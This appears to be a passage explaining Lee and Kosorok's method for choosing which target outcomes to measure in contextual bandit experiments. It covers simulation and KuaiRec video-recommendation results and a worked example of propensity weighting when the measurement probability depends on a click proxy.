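Lee and Kosorok's simulations had eight actions, 256 policies, 100,000 rounds and 3,000 target measurements. The full method had substantially lower regret than versions that used only decision relevance or only remaining uncertainty. It also beat measuring at random and measuring the first 3,000 targets. When the proxy carried no information about the size of the remaining error, it made no difference whether the method decided to measure the target before or after seeing the proxy. As the proxy became more informative, deciding afterwards gave lower regret. The gain was larger when the information was about contexts where the policies disagreed.

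In the KuaiRec experiment, the system chose one of five videos in each of 22,417 rounds, with nine candidate policies. The proxy was whether the user watched for more than seven seconds, and the target was the share of the video watched, capped at 1. The experiment compared the full method with a version that used decision relevance but ignored the proxy when deciding what to measure. Across budgets from 2% to 24% of targets, the full method's advantage was clearest at 4% to 8%. At 2%, an initial period of measuring every target used 77% of the budget, leaving little to allocate. At the highest budgets, both versions had enough targets to learn well. At some budgets, the full method had lower regret during the run, but its final policy had about the same value as the other version's.

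The KuaiRec test gave the method an advantage because Lee and Kosorok fitted its prediction models on a separate part of the dataset where the targets were known. A new system would have to use the few targets it measures to learn where its predictions are uncertain.

A shop that collects its next log this way has to store the probability of measuring each visit, because that probability now depends on the click. If it divided by the overall rate of 0.2, as r-IPS and r-DR do under the assumption that $p$ depends only on the context, it would estimate purchase rates of 0.20 for A and 0.34 for B instead of 0.10 and 0.14. Dividing by the stored probabilities gives the correct rates on average.
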